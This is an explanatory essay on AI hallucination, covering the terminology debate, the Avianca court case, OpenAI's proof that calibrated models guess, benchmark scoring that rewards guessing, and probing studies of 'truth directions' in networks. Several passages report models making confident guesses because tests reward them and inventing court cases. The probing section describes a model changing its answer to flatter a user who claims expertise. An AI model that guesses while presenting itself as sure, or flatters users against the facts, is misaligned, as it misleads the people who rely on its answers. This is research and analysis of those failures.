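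The word might also mislead people about who is responsible, since we don't usually blame a person for hallucinating. Pantsar and Fabry suspect that companies like it because it hides a weakness in their products, though OpenAI's technical report did warn in a footnote that the word might encourage people to think of the model as human, and then kept using it. "Fabricated" has the opposite fault. It makes ChatGPT seem too guilty, because it sounds like something a forger does.

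Other words can shift blame just as well. Schwartz told the court that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which makes it sound like a dishonest research assistant. The rules required the lawyers to check what they filed, whether it came from a junior colleague or a program, so Castel didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can assure anyone. His penalty would have made as much sense if he had called the cases hallucinations, confabulations or bullshit.

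How much the word "hallucination" changes what users believe is an empirical question that arguments about its meaning can't settle. Pantsar and Fabry point to evidence that people readily treat machines as human. In tests, judges who had to tell people from computers by text alone mistook computers for people more often than the reverse. That makes the worry reasonable, but it shows how people react to machines, not how one word affects them. Researchers could test the word directly by showing several groups the same invented case, calling it a hallucination for one group and a factual error for another, and asking each group what caused it, who was to blame and whether they would trust the next answer.

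Schwartz was misled by a different comparison. He thought of ChatGPT as a search engine, which has to find a case somewhere before it can return it. When Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases, he supposed they might be unpublished or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he told the court. A warning that chatbots hallucinate might have given him the wrong idea about why ChatGPT produced *Varghese*, but it could also have led him to check the cases in a law library before LoDuca signed anything.

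## A wrong birthday: why models guess

In May 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3, a widely used open model from China, for the birthday of one of the researchers, Adam Tauman Kalai. They asked for just the day and month, and only if the model knew. According to OpenAI's paper on hallucination, three separate attempts produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". Kalai was born in autumn, so all three were wrong. Even without knowing anything about him, a reader could tell that at least two were false, because the three dates differ.

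The same model would very probably give Albert Einstein's birthday correctly, by the same procedure. Some people conclude that "hallucination" doesn't pick out anything special about the wrong answers. The best-known version of this argument comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI. He called language models "dream machines" and said that in some sense "hallucination is all LLMs do" (quoted in Willison 2023). On his account, a prompt starts the dream, the model draws on its hazy recollection of its training documents, and the result is usually useful. People call it a hallucination only when they deem it factually incorrect.

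Karpathy is right about the procedure. In the Saturn example, the software drew "sixth" and "fifth" in the same way. But he uses "hallucination" for two things, the dreaming that produces every output and the outputs that turn out false. Even if every output is a hallucination in the first sense, most may still be true. He also has to assume that some outputs are factually incorrect to explain when people use the word, so his remark doesn't support the strong thesis.

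It could still be right that nothing about the model distinguishes Einstein's birthday from Kalai's. The mathematics in OpenAI's paper suggests otherwise.

### Producing sentences and marking them

The paper divides a finite set of plausible strings into valid strings, V, and errors, E. It assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains plenty, but the aim is to show that a base model would produce errors even without any to copy.

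The next step is to imagine a marking task. Half the strings in the task come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. The marker has to decide of each string whether it is valid. A language model can do this job if we look up the probability it gives to a string and pass the string when that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The paper then proves that

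error rate ≥ 2 × (marking error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate on the left is the probability that the model generates an error. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the strings it passes and the total probability of those strings in the source of the training text.

The proof covers the two ways a marker can go wrong. It can pass an error, which happens only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The same error appears in the marking task with probability 1/(2|E|), so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to its marking error rate. The marker can also fail a valid string because the model gives it a probability of 1/|E| or less. If δ is small, the model gives all the strings the marker fails about as much total probability as they have in the source. The valid strings among them account for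 only a little of that, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

Suppose there are 1,000 people, each with one of 365 possible birthdays. Then 1,000 sentences of the form "Mia's birthday is 1 April" are true and 364,000 are false. Suppose also that the source produces each true sentence equally often, and that 800 of them happen to appear in the training text. Names don't reveal birthdays, so the best the model can do for the other 200 people is to spread its probability evenly over the dates.

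- When it generates a sentence, it picks one of those 200 people 20 per cent of the time, and the date is wrong in 364 cases out of 365. Its error rate is about 19.9 per cent.
- When it marks, it gives each of the 200 missing true sentences a probability of 1/365,000. This is just below 1/364,000, so it fails them all. They make up a fifth of the valid half of the task, and it makes no other mistakes, so its marking error rate is 10 per cent.
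- It passes the 800 sentences it has seen, which have a total probability of 0.8 both in the model and in the source, so δ is zero.

The theorem therefore guarantees an error rate of at least 0.2 − 1,000/364,000, or about 19.7 per cent, which is very close to the actual rate.

The model could avoid these errors by never mentioning the 200 people, but then δ would rise to 0.2 and the guarantee would disappear. Pretraining works against this because the source will eventually produce a sentence about one of them, and the penalty for a sentence the model gave zero probability is infinite.

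A model with a small δ is calibrated in a weak sense. Calibration means that probabilities match how often things happen, so it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala had already proved a similar result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), for models that answer no prompts and never say "I don't know". Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", and a model that predicts text well will give some probability to many sentences like this one. If it uses those probabilities to write such sentences, nearly all of them will be false.

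### Facts that appear once

In the example we assumed that 200 birthdays were missing. A developer can't count the facts missing from a real training text, but can estimate their share with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Dividing the number of observations that occur exactly once in a sample by the size of the sample gives an estimate of the probability that the next observation will be new.

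Suppose our training text consists of 1,609 birthday sentences, drawn at random with repetition. On average, about 200 of the thousand people won't appear, and about 322 will appear exactly once. Dividing 322 by 1,609 gives 0.20, which is the probability that the next sentence will be about somebody new.

Facts that appear only once matter because a text with many of them probably leaves out many others. A model may still remember the facts it has seen once perfectly well.

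OpenAI's paper puts the result in round numbers: if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. The full formula subtracts some corrections, which depend on N, the number of training examples:

error rate ≥ (share seen once) − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million examples and a δ of zero, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 18 per cent. With only 1,609 examples, the third term is nearly 2, so the formula guarantees nothing, although the model in the example still gets a fifth of its birthdays wrong.

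The result also explains why base models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data. But it doesn't explain every kind of hallucination. Invented references have been among the best-known failures, even though most real references appear in several places because authors and publishers advertise their work. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may have too little capacity to store them all accurately, and that looking them up in a database would help. Decided court cases are probably similar, since later judgments cite many of them. Letter counting goes wrong for a different reason. Asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 returned two or three. Its software had split the word into pieces such as "EEP". A related model that writes out its reasoning spelled the word letter by letter and returned the correct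 count of one.

Adding more "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough to prevent the birthday errors. If people in that text answer birthday questions with "I don't know" 30 per cent of the time, a calibrated model will do so about 30 per cent of the time too. It will be copying how often the writers didn't know, which has little to do with which birthdays are missing from its own training.

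None of this makes hallucination inevitable. The paper describes a simple system that never hallucinates. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" when neither can answer. The system avoids errors because it isn't calibrated to ordinary text, and developers can also give up calibration when they train a language model further.

### Who draws the line between valid strings and errors?

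In the theorem, E can be any set of plausible strings absent from the training text, whether or not they are false. If the training text never mentioned Tuesdays, E could be the set of plausible strings that do, and the inequality would still hold. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that language models produce falsehoods, and so doesn't refute the strong thesis. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that they sidestep disputes about definition by analysing "an abstract set of errors".

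So the researchers put "Kalai was born on 3 July" into E because of when he was born. If he had been born on 3 July, the first of DeepSeek-V3's three dates would belong in V, without any change to the model's weights. The theorem presupposes that somebody can sort outputs into true and false ones, and it can't show that they are right to do so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think the outputs are meaningless, could accept every line of the proof and describe E as the set of strings that a reader would naturally *take* to be false statements.

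Validity in this sense also differs from truth. "I don't know" counts as valid by definition, so nobody has to decide whether it is true when a model produces it. The division also requires that the prompt and response together determine whether a string is an error. The 2025 paper describes exceptions, such as when someone asks about phones, means landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. "A bat is stuck in the window" would cause the same problem. These cases limit what the theorem covers, but they don't include a birthday in a fixed format.

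The presupposition does create a problem for anyone who uses this mathematics to defend the strong thesis, for example by arguing that truth doesn't apply to models' outputs because models are bound to produce falsehoods. If truth didn't apply to the outputs, there would be no falsehoods for the theorem to predict.

### Guessing for marks

Further training is meant to remove a base model's errors, and it does remove many. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors largely to how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A model that picks a date at random has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while "I don't know" always gets none. Over 3,650 such questions, guessing produces about ten correct answers and 3,640 wrong ones, and the model that guesses ranks above an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know". Developers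 use these scores to choose between models and training methods. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

The blogger Scott Alexander compares models to pupils taking tests in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*. He used to guess on multiple-choice questions, as most pupils do. But when a question asked for a name he didn't know, he never wrote "John Smith". That guess would occasionally have been right, but it wasn't worth the embarrassment. He argues that models guess every time because they have no shame. He dislikes the word "hallucination" because it makes an ordinary strategy look like madness.

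This describes what tests reward better than it describes pretraining, which does penalise wrong guesses, although Alexander says it doesn't. Suppose all 365 dates are equally likely. A model that spreads its probability evenly over them gets a penalty of ln 365, or about 5.90. A model that puts 90 per cent on one date and spreads the rest evenly gets about 8.18 on average. Pretraining therefore favours the first model. The software still has to draw one date and print it afterwards, which may be part of why the question about Kalai got three different answers, though DeepSeek-V3 had also been through further training.

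The comparison with pupils leaves out the audience as well. An examiner knows that a tick in box C may be a guess. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday usually doesn't know that the answer is one, and may write it on a card. (Whether anything inside the network registers the difference is a separate question, which researchers have studied by looking at its internal activity.)

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right one earns 1, and "I don't know" gets 0. If a model has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score for answering is

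*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 75 per cent gives a penalty of 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which is a slip.)

| Chance of being right | Answering, no penalty | Answering, penalty 1 | Answering, penalty 3 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 60 per cent | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0 |
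| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | 0 |

At 60 per cent confidence, answering raises the expected score when a mistake loses one point, but lowers it when a mistake loses three. Without a penalty, answering always raises the expected score, even if the answer is a random birthday. Some school examinations have long deducted points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. The penalty needs to be stated because no single threshold suits every question, since a wrong capacity limit for a lift is more harmful than a wrong acronym. The proposal's weakness, which its authors acknowledge, is that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure they want it to be.

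### Errors and abstentions in 2026

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* sorts answers into correct, incorrect and "not attempted", which separates ignorance from error. Kalai and colleagues used it to compare two small OpenAI models. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and did not answer the rest. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

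When they then told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would count and that it should make its best guess, its correct answers rose to 21.8 per cent and its errors to 76.7 per cent. So most of the older model's extra errors need not mean that it knew less. GPT-5-mini also seems to have abstained on the questions it was less likely to get right. When it was free to abstain, about 43 per cent of its answers were correct, but only about 9 per cent of the additional answers it gave when told to guess were correct.

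In February 2026 they ran four larger models on the same questions, first with no special instructions and then with a check in which each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point.

| Model | Right / wrong / no answer | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
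| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated how they would be scored, the models with the check scored higher at every penalty. With penalties of three or nine points, all four models without it scored below zero, worse than if they had left every question unanswered.

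Newer models have done better on a different test. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. When *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced this test of 6,000 questions, the best model scored 4.8 out of a possible 100, and only three models scored above zero. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57 per cent, but Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 20, which implies that it got about 37 per cent wrong and abstained on 6 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra led with a net score of 44, according to Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 with 67 per cent right, which leaves about 24 per cent wrong and 9 per cent unanswered. The company also lists a revised version of the test, so comparisons over the year are rough.

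The "hallucination rate" depends on the denominator. Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 24 per cent of all the questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all the questions a model did not get right, including those it left unanswered, which gives Fable about 73 per cent. By this measure, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, came first on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard with 1 per cent. A model can score that low while getting very few answers right, provided it hardly ever guesses. OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a small model that has no Māori and can simply answer "I don't know", whereas a model with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

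### One process in people

If the argument from a single process worked, it would also apply to human perception and memory, which produce both truths and errors by one process. The same eyes and brain that show a stick as straight in air show it as bent when it stands in water. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going. A week later, people who had been asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other were more likely than others to remember broken glass, though the film showed none. They remembered the glass in much the same way as they remembered the cars. "There was broken glass" was still false, and the shared process doesn't mean that all remembering is misremembering.

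Some scientists talk about people the way Karpathy talks about models. The neuroscientist Anil Seth calls perception a "controlled hallucination" because he thinks the brain constantly predicts what is in front of it. But he calls it "controlled" because, in ordinary seeing, signals from the world keep correcting the predictions, which they largely fail to do in a hallucination.

A language model's output can depend on the facts, much as a person sees red because a car is red, although the model's connection runs through other people's writing. Einstein was born on 14 March. If he had been born in June, encyclopaedias would give a date in June, and so, very probably, would a model trained on them. There is no such connection for the 200 people missing from the training text. If one of them had been born on a different day, the model's output would have been the same. A critic who concludes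 from such cases that a model has no connection with any facts goes too far, because one process can be connected with some facts and not with others, in a machine as in a person.

This difference isn't the same as the difference between true and false. A guess at a missing birthday will be right about once in 365 attempts. Karpathy's remark applies fully to that correct guess, since the model produced it the same way it would have produced a wrong one. The correct guess isn't a hallucination under OpenAI's definition, because it is true, but it is one under a definition that includes unsupported outputs. A user who asked again would probably get a different date.

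## Probing experiments: does the network distinguish true from false?

The three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai look just like a right one. The network's internal activity might still differ between true and false sentences, or between facts it has learned and facts it hasn't. Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, doubts that present models can distinguish true from false in any useful way. He argues that models represent tokens, but only propositions are true or false, so truth can't constrain what the models generate.

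Mácha separates two problems. A model has a truth source problem if it has no reliable source of information about which propositions are true. Training text mixes truths with errors, and users may be wrong or try to mislead. A model has a truth representation problem if it cannot store a proposition as true or false, however good its source. A table of capital cities filled in by a careless clerk has only the source problem. If someone cuts the words out of an accurate atlas and puts them in a sack, the sack has only the representation problem, because the information about each country is lost.

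Mácha thinks language models have both problems, and that the representation problem is the main reason they make things up. He defines a proposition inside a machine as a separate unit that has a truth value or a probability, that training or design links to a checkable fact, and that an engineer can change without disturbing other units. Current models don't seem to have units that an engineer can change in this way. He cites De Cao and colleagues, who edited a model to answer "Windhoek" instead of "Namibia" when asked for the capital of Namibia. The edit also made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" to a question about the capital of Russia.

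This is good evidence that a model doesn't store each fact in a separate place, but the model could still represent the facts. If someone draws a map on a rubber sheet and pulls Windhoek to a new position, Moscow will move a little too, but the sheet was still a map of both cities. Mácha grants that models represent propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors (the lists of numbers a network computes with), so his objection is mainly to the form of the representations.

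His explanation of why models make things up is also doubtful. A model with a separate slot for every proposition would still have nothing to put in the slot for a birthday missing from its training text, which is a problem with the training data. Better representations might help the model detect the gap, but the lower bound that Kalai and colleagues proved applies to a calibrated base model however it stores what it has learned.

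Mácha describes hallucinations as false statements, so he isn't defending the strong thesis. His claim is about the machine that produces those statements, and experiments can test part of that claim.

### How a probe works

Researchers start with statements already labelled true or false. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on each sentence. Each of the model's 32 successive layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. The researchers recorded the list for the full stop, because at that point the network can combine information from the whole sentence.

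They then fitted a probe to 1,116 of the sentences. The probe has one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers and calculates

probability of "true" = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the recorded list minus the average list for the training sentences, and w · h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Suppose there were only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1. A sentence with the numbers (0.9, 0.3) would get 2 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.5, which the formula turns into a probability of 0.82. A sentence with (−0.4, 0.6) would get −1.4, or a probability of 0.20. Fitting the probe means adjusting the weights until true sentences get high probabilities and false ones low. The network doesn't change. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity. If the probe works, researchers call this direction a "truth direction".

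The last step is to test the probe on the remaining 478 sentences and then on other topics. A common score is the chance that the probe ranks a random true sentence above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, a coin toss scores 0.5, and a probe that gets every pair backwards scores 0. Testing on other topics matters because a probe with thousands of weights can easily rely on a feature that happens to correlate with truth in one set of sentences.

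Even the simple sentences about cities bear on Mácha's claim. "Paris" and "France" can each appear in true or false sentences, so neither token alone shows whether a sentence is true. The probe can succeed only if the network's activity depends on how the words are combined.

### Truth directions and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that a classifier could separate true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then presented evidence that a single direction in that activity was enough to separate them, and that it also worked for new topics and sentence structures. After these results, language models seemed to have a general internal marker of truth.

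Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in "Still no lie detector for language models" (2024) that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements. This is more damaging than a failure on an unfamiliar subject. A probe could do well on "Paris is in France" just by detecting that the two names belong together. Such a probe would also classify "Paris is not in France" as true, because it contains the same two names.

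*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that whether a probe still works on negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe. Its experiment trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones, using models of increasing ability. Any score above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low threshold. According to Poulis and colleagues, the directions the probes found carried over well to simple logical variations but less well to broad question-answering tests.

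Their own results suggest how both sides could be right. In layers 4 to 10 of the Llama model, a probe trained on "is in" scored close to 0 on "is not in", as expected if it was detecting which names belong together. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements. Lennart Bürger and colleagues had argued that the model represents truth along two directions, one that flips when "not" is added and one that doesn't. Poulis and colleagues found that the two were about equally important at layer 12, the layer Bürger had studied, but that the one that doesn't flip mattered more in later layers. Researchers who each examine only one layer can therefore reach quite different conclusions about the same model.

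The later directions sometimes generalize surprisingly well. At layer 25, a probe trained only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on average on statements about cities, including negated ones. But a probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also changed the direction almost completely. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so larger models may behave differently.

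### True, false and neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) object in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that a probe with two labels forces every statement into one of them. They assembled three sets of statements, including negated ones, and added a third label. The examples below are slightly shortened.

| Set | Statements | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 7,252 | Mâcon is in France. | Dharān is in Ecuador. | Staakess is in Marbate. |
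| Medicines | 6,903 | PR-104 treats tumours. | Zolpidem treats angina. | Alostat treats candigemia. |
| Words | 8,500 | A corsage is a nosegay. | A towner isn't a resident. | A kharter isn't a greging. |

The names in the last column are invented. Software assembled them from letter sequences that occur in real names, and the researchers removed any they found in databases, dictionaries or Google searches, which left 219 of the 500 city names.

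Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define a statement as neither true nor false for a model if what the model has learned supports neither the statement nor its negation strongly enough. This differs from the meaning of "neither" in the strong thesis. If a model has never encountered the name "Bissau", then "Bissau is in Congo" is "neither" for that model, but the statement is still false.

They write this definition in terms of probabilities, which doesn't quite work. A model that has no information about Mia's birthday and assigns every date the same probability gives "Mia's birthday isn't 1 April" a probability of 364/365. Unless the threshold is extremely high, "Mia's birthday is 1 April" then counts as false for the model, when it should count as "neither". They must be using "support" to mean something more like evidence.

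Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared six methods on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes built for two labels often classed invented cities as true or false with high confidence, even when they could abstain. Asking the models directly was also unreliable, because they tended to overuse one answer. The probe that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad developed combines a separate classifier for each label and examines every token in the statement. Its average scores are below, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

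| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The probe also works on other topics, but usually with a clear drop in its score. The researchers also tested whether the network uses the information the probe detects. They shifted the network's activity along the "true" direction just before the end of a statement and measured how likely different endings became. With the larger shift, the probability of the correct ending changed differently from that of a random ending in 41 of 48 combinations of model and topic. This is better evidence that the network uses the information than a high score alone, because a probe can detect information that plays no part in producing the output.

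Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as opposites, since the "true" and "false" directions aren't exactly opposed. The mismatch may be partly due to their method, in which each classifier separates one group of statements from the other two combined. If the statements with invented names lie off to one side, they affect both directions, which then won't be exact opposites even if the true and false statements lie along a single line.

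### Familiar names and known facts

The "neither" signal may only separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Both names in these statements are invented, so none of them puts an invented city in a real country. A classifier could identify these statements by detecting unusual strings of letters, without measuring how much support a statement has. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their invented statements are stand-ins for things a model hasn't learned, and that researchers should check the results against more natural examples.

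A signal for unfamiliar names could still be useful. If it worked for court cases, software could have flagged *Varghese* before Schwartz relied on it. But it probably wouldn't have flagged the invented quotation from *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, which is a real case. It could also miss a wrong birthday for Kalai. His name appears on many research papers, so a model may well recognize it without having learned when he was born. To prevent that error, the network would need a signal about the particular fact. Researchers could look for one by comparing familiar people whose birthdays appear in the training text with familiar people whose birthdays don't.

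### What else a probe might detect

A successful probe has found a pattern in the network's internal activity that correlates with truth in the statements used to test it. The pattern might represent truth, but it might instead represent what people commonly assert or what sounds plausible. Testing the probe on statements like "Paris is in France" can't rule out any of these explanations, because such statements are true, commonly asserted and plausible.

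The lists of five cities count against the simplest version of the second explanation. Presumably nobody had ever written that exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany, so how often a sentence has been repeated can't explain how a probe reached 0.82 on such lists. Common opinion about the separate facts, such as that Munich is in Germany, could still have influenced the result.

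Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, report results that make it hard to say probes track literal truth. They trained probes on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. Probes trained on any one kind did well on the others. But one of the fictional statements labelled true is that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor, which is true only in the novel. An ethical example is "I told the jury the correct information". There is no speaker or jury to check this against, so the label reflects only that it is a decent thing to do. If one direction groups these sentences with "Water boils at 100°C at sea level", it may be tracking what people accept in the relevant setting.

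Ying and colleagues also tested whether probes track truth or what a user expects. In one set of statements, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the researchers counted true statements as lies because they go against the user's request. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth should score near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations should score near 1. Probes trained on the ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently.

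The probes did about as badly at detecting flattery. The model first answered a science question on its own, then saw it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and preferred a different answer. The probes could barely distinguish cases where the model switched to the user's answer from cases where it kept its own. They scored 0.74 on the base version of the model but 0.62 after it was trained to be an assistant, so this training may change how the model represents such answers.

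A probe trained on all the sets did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have some directions that mark many kinds of truth and others that mark only one. It isn't clear that the most general direction has much to do with giving true answers. When they steered a smaller model along it, the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one fell by about 7 per cent. Steering along the narrower directions raised the odds by about 5 per cent on average. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a combination of narrower ones, useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it.

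### A test that would separate the explanations

A better test would use statements on which the explanations disagree. Mácha mentions the myth that humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, which appears in large collections of text much more often than the truth does. Place names can also help, since Petrópolis sounds Greek but is in Brazil. Suppose researchers trained a probe on ordinary statements and then tried it on these:

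| Statement | If it tracks truth | If it tracks common assertion | If it tracks how plausible the words sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans use only 10 per cent of their brains. | low | high | unclear |
| Humans use their whole brains. | high | low | unclear |
| Petrópolis is in Greece. | low | low | high |
| Petrópolis is in Brazil. | high | high | low |

Researchers would need hundreds of statements of each kind, half of them negated. They would also need a model whose developer had published its training text, so that they could count how often people assert each statement.

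Even then, a high score for the myth about brains would be ambiguous. Someone who has read the myth fifty times may sincerely believe it, and we wouldn't say she is tracking popularity instead of truth. Researchers could avoid this problem by training a small model from scratch on text about imaginary towns. The text would include town archives, which prove accurate wherever other records can be used to check them, and gossip columns, which are often wrong. For some towns, nine gossip columns would give a wrong founding date and a single archive entry would give the right one.

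The researchers would then train a probe on matters where the archives and columns agree and test it on the disputed dates. If the probe scored the archive's date higher, the number of assertions couldn't explain the result. Nor could plausibility, provided the wrong dates were as ordinary as the right ones. The researchers could then steer the network along the probe's direction to see whether its answers changed. A sceptic might say that the network had only learned to follow reliable sources, but most people also rely on such sources to learn when a town was founded.

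### Getting things wrong

A positive result would count against the weak thesis that models don't make mistakes. If a network tracks which statements are true and its answers depend on this, "the model got it wrong" means that the model failed at something it was, in some sense, doing, and not only that a reader found the output false. Calling a false answer a lie takes more evidence. Ying and colleagues call it "lying" when the model changes its answer to please the user, but this assumes that the model believed its first answer.

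Mácha has a more general argument against attributing beliefs to models. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that we can interpret someone as having beliefs only if most of them are true and consistent by our own standards. Mácha thinks models produce too many falsehoods to meet this condition. David Chalmers, whom he is criticising, points out that people give many wrong answers too. Researchers also often test models on hard questions, and nobody counts routine correct answers, such as that Paris is in France, so it is easy to overestimate how much of a model's output is false. Mácha's stronger point is that people make mistakes against a background of beliefs they can use to justify what they say. Probes haven't shown that models have such a background, because separating true statements from false ones doesn't require being able to give reasons for them.

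In most of these experiments the model reads the statements rather than writing them, so the labels don't settle whether its own outputs can be true. But Ying and colleagues used Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, to write four of their five kinds of statement, and then removed ambiguous ones by hand. They didn't need to look inside Gemini to do this. If its words have their public meaning, a sentence such as "A triangle has three sides" is true whether or not Gemini has a truth direction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the words lack that meaning because no speaker intended anything by them. If they are right, finding a truth direction wouldn't supply the meaning, because a network could register that a sentence is true without intending to tell anyone anything.
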